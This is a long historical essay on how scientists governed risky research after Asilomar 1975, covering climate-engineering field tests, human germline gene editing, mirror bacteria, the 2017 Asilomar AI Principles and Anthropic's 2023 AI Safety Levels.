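The organisers banned daily reporting and quoting speakers without their consent, because they thought partial accounts would mislead people. Journalists had accepted a similar bargain in 1975.

The conference organisers wanted voluntary guidelines for the "least harmful and lowest risk" research and testing. The ETC Group, which had already opposed nanoparticles and the synthetic biologists' screening plan, replied in *SIGN ON! Open Letter Opposing Asilomar Geoengineering Conference* that the world's nations and peoples first had to decide whether climate engineering was acceptable at all.

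MacCracken's description of the meeting partly supports them. When it closed, he told KQED that its purpose had been to work out the "processes and procedures" scientists should think about as they did this research. In its closing statement, the committee said that nobody yet knew enough to judge whether these methods should be used, and that "further research is essential" (Leinen, 2011, *The Asilomar International Conference on Climate Intervention Technologies*). So the participants treated the need for research as settled, while leaving open whether anyone should ever cool the planet.

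The meeting was much more inclusive than its predecessor, with historians, philosophers, economists, lawyers, environmental groups and public critics of climate engineering among the guests. According to the organisers' press release, *Unprecedented International Conference Focuses on Social and Ecological Ramifications of Climate Intervention*, one guest, Paul Craig of the Sierra Club, had expected "a bunch of engineering types proposing to engineer the planet" and was surprised to see the word "humility" on slides. But attendance was by invitation, and the fifteen countries represented were a small share of those whose rainfall might change.

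### Two lists of principles

The Asilomar committee drew much of its advice from the Oxford Principles. An informal group of British academics, two of whom had served on the Royal Society's working group, had sent the principles to a House of Commons inquiry after the society published its report. The MPs endorsed them, and then the government did too (Rayner, Heyward and colleagues, 2013, *The Oxford Principles*). The committee published its own five recommendations in November 2010.

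| | Oxford Principles | Asilomar recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Regulate climate engineering as a public good | Make the collective benefit of humankind and the environment the main purpose of research |
| The public | Notify and consult those affected, and ideally obtain their prior informed consent | Provide for public participation and consultation in planning, oversight and decision-making |
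| Openness | Disclose research plans and publish all results, including negative ones | Work openly and cooperatively, and disclose the data needed to assess a technique |
| Assessment | Have an independent body assess environmental and socio-economic impacts, including vested interests | Carry out repeated, independent technical assessments |
| Government | Have robust governance in place before any decision on deployment | Clarify who oversees large-scale research and who pays for damage |

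The Asilomar committee added liability for damage and asked assessors to consider what people would fail to learn if an experiment did not go ahead. It weakened the Oxford version in other ways. Its recommendation on the public has "consent" in the title but not in the text. It asked only for technical assessments, where the Oxford group had also wanted socio-economic ones, and it called for government oversight only of large-scale research. Schäfer writes that none of the five recommendations is mainly about technical questions, which slightly overstates the case for the one on assessment. Still, the list has nothing like the containment levels of 1975, and researchers could not satisfy it by buying better equipment.

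Rayner and colleagues say they made as few assumptions as possible, but they did assume that at least some research should take place. They add that few people wanted to stop it altogether, and name the ETC Group as an exception. A 2012 *Nature* editorial criticized the principles for not specifying what anyone should do. Rayner and colleagues reply that a rule against medical negligence is also abstract, and nobody would want to abolish it. The comparison is limited, because a negligent doctor can end up in court, while nobody had the job of holding a climate engineer to the Oxford Principles.

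Even the idea of a public good does not settle who counts as affected or whether losers must be compensated. Suppose that cooling the planet saved one country £10 billion in heat damage and cost another £4 billion in lost harvests. If the rule is that nobody may end up worse off, the plan fails unless the winner compensates the loser. Under the weaker Kaldor–Hicks criterion, the plan passes because the winner *could* pay £4 billion and still come out ahead, even if it never pays. Rayner and colleagues set out both rules without choosing between them. They also leave open whether people count as affected only if a project has material effects on them, or also if it offends their moral or cultural beliefs.

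### Do harmless tests need extra rules?

Many scientists thought that existing checks, such as peer review and environmental impact assessment, were enough for small tests. In 2013 Edward Parson and David Keith proposed two limits in *Science*. According to *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013), the proposal would ban experiments above an upper limit, where the effect on the environment becomes discernible, and let those below a lower limit go ahead without restriction.

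There is a good case for this. Reviewers know how to judge physical effects, and extra scrutiny would fall on experiments that affect the air less than an ordinary ship does. Scientists can also easily describe an experiment's purpose in a different way. An American project called E-PEACE ran an outdoor experiment on cloud formation that was clearly relevant to climate engineering, but its scientists did not describe it that way and it attracted less attention. If the rules depend on an experiment's stated purpose, some scientists will change how they describe their work.

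Schäfer and Low (2014), in *Asilomar moments*, argue against relying on existing checks. In their view, people decide what counts as a risk by developing a shared account of what is at stake, which is not a technical matter, and the rules follow from that account. Discussion of recombinant DNA had narrowed to technical risk, so scientists could plausibly claim the authority to manage it, but discussion of climate engineering kept widening to include politics and ethics. They conclude that rules limited to physical risk would lack legitimacy, and that even a test with negligible physical effects needs additional governance. Schäfer, Irvine and colleagues (2013), in *Field tests of solar climate engineering*, had gone further and advised scientists not to run even small tests until some form of international cooperation existed.

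The weak step in this argument is inferring what the rules must cover from what people worry about. Some people believe that aircraft already spray chemicals to control the weather, but that doesn't mean airlines need a permit for vapour trails. The worry that research will create companies and careers that depend on deployment is different, because it would be a good reason for extra rules even if few people held it. So I would base the case for more governance on the merits of each concern, and treat its popularity as a reason to look into it.

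### A bathful of water

The argument's first real case was the British project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). With £1.6 million of public money, its engineers planned to tether a balloon a kilometre up and pump about 150 litres of water through a hose to test the equipment. Environmental groups protested that there had been too little public consultation, and the funders postponed the test while the team asked people what they thought.

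Stilgoe and colleagues report on 29 interviews, mostly with scientists and people from campaign or aid groups, and a workshop for 15. Participants widely agreed that the test posed no direct environmental risk but was contentious anyway. "The purpose was the problem," said one. The team had sought critical but constructive people, so the interviews cannot show how common this view was. Matthew Watson, one of the three authors, led SPICE.

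The team then learned that Hugh Hunt, a SPICE engineer, and Peter Davidson, a consultant who had mentored at the workshop where the project began, had applied to patent a balloon system for spraying particles before the project existed. In May 2012 Watson called off the test, citing the patent and the lack of rules for such experiments, although he found it "hard to imagine a more environmentally benign experiment". Cressey reports in *Canceled* that nobody suggested anyone had acted improperly. Davidson said the main funder had known he might hold intellectual property, and Hunt called patents completely normal in engineering. Hunt also gave a more mundane reason in Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*: the team had "had enough of waiting" for the funder's approval. The laboratory and computer work continued.

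The test had passed ordinary review by university ethics committees. The funder had rules on conflicts of interest, and applying them more strictly might have revealed the patent sooner. But the patent mattered because of the wider debate. The SPICE team learned of it and treated it as a reason to stop, whereas most guests at Asilomar in 1975 had not known about Stanford's patent application.

### A flight that would have released nothing

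Harvard's SCoPEx experiment was more ambitious. The scientists wanted to send a balloon about 20 kilometres up, release a kilogram or so of mineral dust, and fly back through the plume to measure it. Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee, roughly the kind of added governance Schäfer and Low had asked for. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment and would have carried no dust.

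The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them. They also opposed the technology itself as dangerous and as a distraction from cutting emissions. The advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until Harvard had heard from people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and in 2024 Harvard announced that it would not proceed. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) describes years of controversy over governance and consent before that announcement.

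A flight that released nothing would have passed any limit on physical effects. SCoPEx is therefore very good evidence for Schäfer and Low's description of the debate. It is weaker evidence for their remedy, because the extra committee did not make the experiment acceptable and people who reject the technology outright have no reason to accept a better-governed test of it.

Scientists from the University of Washington tried to attract less attention when they began spraying fine sea-salt particles in April 2024 from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that houses a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. They wanted to learn how such a plume travels, as a step towards brightening clouds at sea. City officials had not known about the test beforehand, and in May they ordered it to stop, saying that it broke the museum's lease. Consultants hired by the city found no measurable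 health risk to people nearby, but council members complained about the secrecy and in June voted unanimously against letting the spraying resume, which ended the tests at Alameda.

Harvard had made much the same mistake with its "renovation" notice in 1976, but the Cambridge council commissioned months of hearings and then allowed the research. The Alameda councillors had a reassuring safety report and refused permission anyway, so the technical case did not decide the outcome. It's less clear that a better reason did, because a dispute about a lease and a lack of notice gave them little occasion to consider whether the world needs to know how to brighten clouds.

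### Public money and private money

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has so far kept a programme with outdoor tests going. In 2025 it announced projects that included five outdoor experiments. Hunt, from SPICE, leads one of them, which is meant to carry tiny samples of mineral dust into the stratosphere and bring them back without releasing any. ARIA said it would publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before each outdoor experiment. The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann objected to the whole programme and compared it to treating cancer with aspirin, because reflecting sunlight leaves the cause of warming in place.

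In late 2026 the programme was still running, with a budget of £56.8 million. ARIA says it funds only a limited number of small outdoor experiments, on questions that models cannot answer. The programme is the best evidence that researchers can accept wider scrutiny and still do experiments. The consultations would face a harder test in a place where local people said no.

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company that three physicists founded in 2023, has raised a comparable sum from investors. Young puts the total at $75 million, most of it from a round announced in October 2025. The company is developing its own reflective particles and the equipment to disperse and monitor them from aircraft, and it wants governments as customers. It has hired a Washington lobbying firm while seeking regulation and possible federal contracts. When it announced the financing, it planned to start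 outdoor experiments in April 2026. In September 2026 it still described its work as research and development, not deployment.

The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, objects that the effects would be unpredictable and uneven, and asks "who gets to control the global thermostat". The Oxford group, Rayner and colleagues, had worried about companies like Stardust. They accepted private involvement and some patents but wanted a presumption against exclusive control by any firm, which Stardust has no obligation to observe. A smaller American company, Make Sunsets, already launches balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "Cooling Credits" to pay for them.

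### Better decisions, or only fewer experiments?

The critics succeeded against university researchers. The SPICE and SCoPEx teams had accepted review by outside panels, which gave opponents a place to object, and a city council had power over the Alameda team through a lease. Companies with private money and proprietary particles faced fewer such obstacles. The critics had opposed the companies too and did not intend this result, but it was unfortunate for anyone who wanted the research to be open and its purposes to be public.

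It is hard to say how much scientists would have learned from the cancelled experiments. They lost the chance to measure how particles and plumes behave in real air, and ARIA still considers the effects of these methods poorly understood. But no small test could have shown what years of spraying would do to a monsoon. Stilgoe and colleagues point out that, given the uncertainties, deployment would itself be an experiment.

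The wider framing improved some decisions. It exposed a financial interest at SPICE and got the Saami a hearing before any balloon flew. ARIA's assessments and consultations also suggest that funders learned something from SPICE. But none of the bodies that stopped these tests had the authority to decide whether a country should pursue the technology. The record supports Schäfer and Low's account of why people objected, but their claim about legitimacy remains mostly untested.

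### Who is supposed to decide

On three of the four checks, climate engineering seems to have been narrowed much less than recombinant DNA was. A wider range of people took part, they discussed politics and ethics from the beginning, and showing that a test was under control did not guarantee permission to run it. Climate engineering does worse on the fourth check, which is where the remaining questions went. In October 2010 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to hold off on climate engineering that might affect biodiversity, with an exception for small, controlled studies. The request is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. Governments discussed climate engineering at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and 2024 but failed to agree on a resolution either time.

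ARIA paid researchers to simulate what might happen if governments tried harder to reach an agreement. In three two-day simulations, 35 academics, campaigners, policy experts and practitioners played governments and other actors negotiating over particles in the stratosphere. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that they never agreed on a framework. National rivalry shaped the talks more than concern about the climate did, and the players often overlooked the scientists in the room. Some exploited the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. ARIA concludes that the world needs more independent research and monitoring, though as a research funder it has an interest in that conclusion. The exercise also gives some support to Parson and Keith, since inspectors can measure the quantity of particles released but not the intention behind the release.

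Lazard (2026) likewise finds in *Planetary Power* that governments and companies increasingly seek a strategic advantage while governance lags behind. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss intervening in the climate. According to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), they met behind closed doors and remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

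Schäfer warned in 2017 that the debate could still narrow, as the genetic engineering debate did after it began with social and ethical questions. Stardust's arguments suggest such a narrowing. Its co-founder Yanai Yedvab says investors are backing "a safe and responsible and controlled option". Another founder, Amyad Spector, and three co-authors argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (December 2026) that engineered particles can help build the measuring tools any decision would need. Better measurement would be useful whoever decides. But a company can supply both the instruments and the particles, and a government that buys both may have chosen a supplier before other countries have agreed on a target temperature.

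## 2015–2026: Gene editing, mirror life and the return to Asilomar

In spring 2015 a team in Guangzhou, China, published the first report of editing human embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The embryos could not have become babies. But changes to an embryo, egg or sperm (the germline) can pass to every later generation, while an edit to a patient's blood cells dies with the patient. A group of American scientists and ethicists had discussed germline editing in California's Napa Valley earlier that year. Shortly before the Chinese paper appeared, they published an article in the journal *Science* asking colleagues to hold off on editing babies. *Emerging ethical perspectives* points out that two of the signatories, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, had organised the 1975 meeting at Asilomar.

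The Napa group's proposal reflected forty years of complaints about Asilomar. In 1974, Berg's group called for a meeting of "involved scientists". According to *Moral reasons to edit the human genome*, the Napa group wanted a globally representative meeting that included the general public and government bodies.

### Two conditions

The science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington that December. Baltimore chaired its twelve-member organising committee, which included Berg. Ten members were scientists or physicians. The other two were Françoise Baylis, a Canadian bioethicist, and Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics.

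This time ethics was on the agenda. In their closing statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), the organisers listed inequality, coercion and the morality of purposefully altering human evolution as problems, along with inaccurate edits. They approved laboratory research on embryos. They said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

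No experiment could satisfy the second condition. For the first time, leading biologists had agreed in writing that even a technique that worked safely might have to wait for other people's approval.

Fourteen months later, a committee of the two American academies concluded that clinical trials of heritable editing "should be permitted" for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. Baylis (2017), in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, objected that the academies had replaced the question the public was supposed to discuss, which was whether anyone should make heritable changes at all. In Baylis's account, the committee assumed that treating disease was permissible and left open only whether to allow enhancement too. According to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, the German Ethics Council noticed a similar shift in opinion, from ruling out heritable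 editing while its risks were unknown to accepting it provided that those risks were measured accurately.

The second summit met in Hong Kong in November 2018. In their *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (National Academies, 2018), its organisers still called clinical use irresponsible but said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials. They asked for independent oversight, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, long-term follow-up and "attention to societal effects". They did not mention societal consensus, which depends on people a research team does not control. The team can pay attention to societal effects on its own by writing a chapter about them.

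Four of the second committee's fourteen members worked on ethics, law or politics, compared with two of twelve in 2015, so the narrowing is hard to blame on who was invited.

### Is consensus impossible?

One of those four, the law professor Alta Charo, thought the 2015 condition unworkable. She asked whether a global consensus was supposed to come from polls or votes. It was "simply impossible", she wrote, and critics were using the phrase to demand an indefinite moratorium. Baylis replied in *Human Genome Editing* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019) that consensus means neither unanimity nor majority rule. In some communities, people talk until the remaining opponents decide it's no longer worth pressing their objection. Baylis suspected that scientists disliked the condition because it would make them share power.

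Charo is right that nobody had said how to tell when the world had agreed, and the Navajo and Quaker procedures that Baylis admires come from communities far smaller than humanity. But there were options between global agreement and a technical checklist. In 2019 Eric Lander, a geneticist who had sat on the first committee, and his colleagues proposed a moratorium of fixed length, after which any country with broad consensus at home could decide for itself. Britain had already shown that a legislature can handle such a question when its Parliament voted in 2015 to allow a technique that replaces a mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA, a small set of genes outside the cell nucleus.

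In a 2014 survey that Baylis cites, 25 of 39 countries banned heritable editing by law and four more did so in guidelines. The US Congress forbids regulators even to review proposals for trials. The academies therefore left the decision with governments, but they had changed their advice about what should settle it. That advice matters when a parliament asks scientists whether to lift a ban.

### The twins

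*The role of scientific self-regulation for the control of genome editing*, published in March 2017, cited Asilomar and Napa as examples of how self-regulation and public deliberation can lead to rules for a new technology. On 25 November 2018, just before the Hong Kong summit, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Their father carried the virus. Specialists immediately responded that doctors can already keep fathers from passing on HIV without editing embryos, as *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* recounts.

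Condemnation was nearly universal. Braun and Meacham (2019), in *The trust game*, count 122 Chinese scientists who signed one open statement against the work. Baltimore repeated in response that nobody should proceed without broad societal consensus. The committee he chaired in Hong Kong criticized the experiment's weak medical purpose, poor design, treatment of research subjects and secrecy, but did not list the lack of consensus among its flaws.

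According to *Making sense of it all*, many members of the international research community had known of He Jiankui's intentions. This seriously weakens the case for self-regulation, because professional norms depend on colleagues speaking up. In 1971, a single telephone call from Robert Pollack had made Berg reconsider. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public that so few people could do such work in the 1970s that one could keep it "under control". By 2018 the tools were cheap and widespread. A Chinese court, rather than a panel of peers, eventually sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

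A scientist who ignored his colleagues' norms might have ignored a citizens' jury too, so the births don't prove that public deliberation would have worked better.

At a third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers called heritable editing unacceptable for the time being and said public debate still had to settle whether it should be used at all. This partly restored the call for societal agreement that was missing in 2018. Commercial interest has since grown. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York start-up that aims to prove that the potential benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Success would address the 2015 condition on safety and efficacy, but not the one requiring broad societal consensus.

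### Three hundred people go back to Asilomar

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA, but nobody debated human gene editing. The historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy organised the four-day meeting, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", with the Science History Institute in Philadelphia. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) is an account by a participant who has also written a history of genetic engineering. The organisers sought out people who had been missing in 1975, including researchers from China and the Global South, social scientists, Indigenous people and campaigners on both sides of the GM argument. The participants included 60 "next-generation leaders", according to *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025).

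The participants divided their time among five themes:

- research on pathogens, and biological weapons;
- artificial intelligence in biotechnology;
- synthetic cells and mirror life;
- engineered organisms outside the laboratory;
- how to frame biotechnology's future, including who controls it and who benefits.

Weapons and deliberate release, which the organisers had kept off the programme in 1975, now had working groups. Cobb describes several hours of discussion about how to measure the environmental risks of released organisms. Someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for this, and was told it did not.

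Other subjects were missing from the discussion, though nobody had ruled them out. Besides embryo editing, Cobb lists gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population, and "gain of function" experiments, which explore how dangerous a virus could become. The organisers had raised gain of function, and critics of gene drives attended. Cobb doesn't claim to know whether these omissions were a collective mistake, but suggests that gain of function may have faded because the meeting concentrated on technology with commercial uses. Few people, if any, directly criticised the industry's focus on profit.

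### Critics inside and outside

On the eve of the anniversary, Benjamin Hurlbut argued in *Taking responsibility* that the important legacy of 1975 was a lasting approach in which scientists govern themselves, rather than the specific safety rules. In Hurlbut's image, scientists steer between two monsters, with technological risk on one side and public reaction and overregulation on the other. In this picture, the public is a hazard to get past.

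*The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (Kosmehl, 2025) gives that reading some support. Naomi Kosmehl works for Save Our Seeds, a European campaign critical of genetic engineering, and attended as one of the younger leaders. She found that most participants worked in biotechnology and that they worried less about harm than about the public's lack of trust. Nobody, she writes, asked why people had stopped trusting the industry. Some sessions turned into discussions of how to lobby ministers. A group drafting safety levels for organisms in the environment ended by suggesting that "safety" be dropped from the title because the framework should also reflect benefits.

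Kosmehl arrived as an opponent and could see only a few of the parallel sessions. Cobb had a warmer impression, especially of the younger researchers, who pressed questions of equity and ownership. Despite their difference in tone, both accounts describe people who talked at length about sharing biotechnology fairly but hardly discussed doing less of it.

Forty-nine organisations had rejected the meeting in advance. In a statement reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), they called it a "closed-door event" that screened its participants and served people with something to gain. Some scientists critical of biotechnology had applied but were not admitted. Kosmehl and other critics did get in, so the screening did not exclude all opposition, but the organisers still chose who would represent it.

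### Twenty-seven requests

The 1975 participants approved a single document, but those in 2025 could not agree on a statement even within each theme. Groups instead wrote separate "entreaties", and the organisers published the 27 that at least a tenth of participants endorsed. Cobb finds the one on artificial intelligence the most detailed. Those on weapons, mirror life and environmental release are also fairly specific and aimed at funders and governments. The broader ones, for example on Indigenous biotechnology, address people who already agree.

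Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) uses the philosophy of language to distinguish a promise, which binds the speaker, from a request, which asks somebody else to act. The biologists of 1975 promised to work only with containment, and the National Institutes of Health could turn that promise into rules. An entreaty is a request, so it contains no commitment from its signatories that a regulator could turn into rules.

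That is a fair account of the result, but the biologists of 1975 could make promises because they had left out everything they could not control. Scientists cannot promise a fair distribution of benefits through what they do in their own laboratories. Still, the signatories of the narrower entreaties could have made promises about their own subjects, such as never to build a mirror cell, without a consensus among 300 people.

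### An organism that specialists said nobody should build

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Living things use almost exclusively right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would have all of its molecules reversed. Nobody has built one, and estimates of how long it would take range from ten to thirty years.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria emerged as a leading candidate, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Enthusiasm faded when the synthetic biologists described the plan to scientists in other fields, The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports. Critics of Asilomar had complained that the organisers invited hardly any ecologists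 or specialists in infection. This time such specialists changed the synthetic biologists' minds, which the ethicists in Virginia apparently had not done.

They reasoned that an immune system might fail to recognise or destroy a mirror bacterium, because antibodies and enzymes have to fit the shape of the molecules they bind. The viruses and single-celled predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control it. It would not necessarily starve, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and bacteria that live on carbon dioxide need little else. Unchecked, it could spread through people, livestock, crops and wild species.

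In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries set this out in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without "compelling evidence for reassurance", as quoted in Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

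Why not contain it, as in 1975? A rough sum shows the difficulty. Suppose precautions reduced the chance of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity to one in a million each year:

1/1,000,000 × 800,000,000 deaths = 800 expected deaths a year

The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and nobody can justify it, but containment would have to be extraordinarily good before the research was worth it. Containment also wouldn't stop a government or terrorist from releasing the bacteria deliberately. The benefit is small because chemists can make mirror molecules, which could yield longer-lasting drugs, without a living mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company working on mirror proteins, says in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that the molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, and that the opposite is true of the bacteria.

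This makes mirror life easier to give up than recombinant DNA would have been for the biologists of 1975, who would have lost their main research tool. Mirror life is still a counterexample to the claim that experts always turn "should we?" into "how can we do it safely?"

### Where to draw the line

By 2026 the debate had moved to where research should stop on the way to a mirror cell. The most likely place is the mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins. At a Washington workshop in September 2025, recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that making one might be a red line, while others saw large obstacles between a ribosome and a living cell. Oehm wants the line drawn well before the final danger, so that crossing it slightly is not fatal. Some chemists want mirror ribosomes because they would make useful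 molecules cheaper to produce.

Scientists disagree about the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses. Several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness and should still work, and Perrin expects drug-resistant germs to be the worse threat. These are serious objections to the more confident forecasts, but a weaker reason to build the organism, because scientists can test immune responses and antibiotics using harmless mirror molecules, and funders are already paying for such tests.

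Containment is also under discussion again. Workshop participants asked whether artificial cells could be weakened so that they depended on supplied nutrients, an idea Sydney Brenner proposed in 1975. The original warning leaves room for this, because evidence of safety would remove the objection. Although the specialists reached a different answer from Asilomar's, they were addressing the same type of question.

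### Which checks improved

Participation improved at the summits and most of all at Asilomar in 2025, though scientists still chose the guests. The people leading the discussion of mirror life are more closely connected than they appear. The researchers first discussed their fears privately in small meetings. Eleven of them then became advisers to the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which requested the Washington workshop and helped to pay for another policy meeting, which the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who signed the warning, told AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed", but so far a small group has decided whom to ask first.

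The agendas improved too. Biologists now discuss weapons, inequality and ownership in public, and the subjects missing in 2025 were missing through neglect or lack of interest rather than by design. The record is mixed on whether specialists still treat control of the risks as the condition for going ahead. They abandoned that approach for mirror life, which they recommended not creating. In gene editing, they set a condition that no technical success could meet, dropped it three years later and have only partly restored it.

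There are still few forums for the omitted questions. Hurlbut helped to organise a rival summit in May 2025 to ask what gene editing means for being human, and Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* reports the summit's call for a charter on human dignity. That call has no more power than the entreaties. National laws on embryos are much stronger, and are the main reason heritable editing remains barred in most countries. Mirror life has no equivalent laws. The United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that the ability to make it was growing, and people have proposed a global moratorium, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and limits on the sale of long mirror DNA. None of these is yet in force, so laboratories can still try to build a mirror ribosome.

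## 2015–2024: How AI companies came to use safety levels

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a study of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. MIRI worked on the danger that future AI systems might become very capable and act against their makers' intentions. Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell had said that such work looked unpromising because people were preparing many years ahead for an unfamiliar problem that few eminent scientists worried about. The study, *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), investigated whether the biologists had faced similar difficulties and succeeded anyway.

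The participants had faced some of these difficulties. The hazard was new, hard to assess and possibly too dangerous to learn about by trial and error. But many eminent biologists were worried about experiments that laboratories could already do. David Baltimore told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence that AI researchers could agree on rules for systems nobody had built.

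Baltimore and Paul Berg both repeated to Grace that the meeting had worked because it kept to scientific issues. Grace counted avoiding government regulation as a benefit to the scientists. When MIRI announced the study, it left open whether that had also been good for society.

### Twenty-three principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held an invitation-only AI conference at Asilomar itself. The guests were mainly AI researchers and entrepreneurs, with some experts in economics, law, ethics and philosophy. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers and guests wrote a set of principles. The organisers distilled a draft from published reports and surveyed the guests before they arrived. At the meeting, small groups revised the draft, sometimes producing several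 rival versions of one principle. The organisers then polled everyone on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

This procedure was more careful than the show of hands in 1975, when participants approved a document they had hardly had time to read. But a 90 per cent rule also favours wording that few people could object to.

The table sorts the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) by their main subject.

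| Main subject | Principles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, power, rights and values | Research goal; judicial transparency; responsibility; human values; personal privacy; liberty and privacy; shared benefit; shared prosperity; human control; non-subversion of social and civic processes; arms race; common good | 12 |
| Technical safety | Safety; failure transparency; value alignment; risks; recursive self-improvement | 5 |
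| How researchers work and plan | Research funding; science-policy link; research culture; race avoidance; capability caution; importance | 6 |

Some principles could go in another row. Value alignment, for example, means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend, which is a technical problem, but somebody also has to choose the goals. Even with one or two principles moved, the AI experts gave more space to benefit, power and rights than to technical safety. They also covered weapons and the distribution of wealth, which the biologists had kept off their programme.

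It was much less clear what anybody had to do. Stilgoe and Maynard (2017), in *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, call the principles good but "rather Motherhood and Apple Pie". Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, complain that the principle of shared benefit gives no guidance on how to share anything in an unequal world. They also point out that the principle of personal privacy covers the data people generate but not the data others collect about them.

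Blue and Hogan also accuse the institute of promoting fears about the distant future while playing down harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. They name prominent critics of the industry who were absent, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. The complaint about attendance is fair, since the institute chose the guests and then spoke of benefits for all humanity. The complaint about subject matter fits the conference sessions better than the principles. Several sessions dealt with superintelligence, while only five of the 23 principles come under "longer-term issues". However, none of the principles mentions discrimination.

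Even if Blue and Hogan are right about the emphasis, the biologists in 1975 concentrated on a hazard they knew how to contain, whereas nobody in 2017 knew how to contain a superintelligent machine. The emphasis on superintelligence was a matter of framing, and some signatories disputed it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that people should not assume limits on future AI but worried that the subject distracted from job losses and terrorism.

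By 2023, 5,720 people had signed the principles, according to the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution that supports them as guiding values but places no duty on companies. In March 2023 the institute cited the principles in an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company stopped, whereas in 1974 a letter with eleven signatures had led every laboratory to pause the recombinant DNA experiments it named.

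### A policy with triggers

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, made the narrower suggestion that a company specify in advance which abilities would require stronger precautions, and stop if those precautions were not ready. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first major AI company to publish such a policy, on 19 September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.

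Asilomar influenced Anthropic's safety levels indirectly, since Anthropic named current laboratory standards as its model, not the 1975 conference. But the levels follow the same basic rule the biologists adopted when they matched four levels of containment to the estimated risk of an experiment.

| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe; for example, a program that only plays chess | No special measures |
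| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Train the model to refuse harmful requests; guard against opportunistic thieves; test for ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows a low level of autonomy | Make theft unlikely to succeed except by states, and expensive for them; have experts try to misuse the model before release |
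| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its product at the time, at ASL-2. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. In a footnote, Anthropic described wider social processes in which AI plays an indirect part as important but "outside the scope of this document". It added that it worked separately on misinformation, bias and effects on society.

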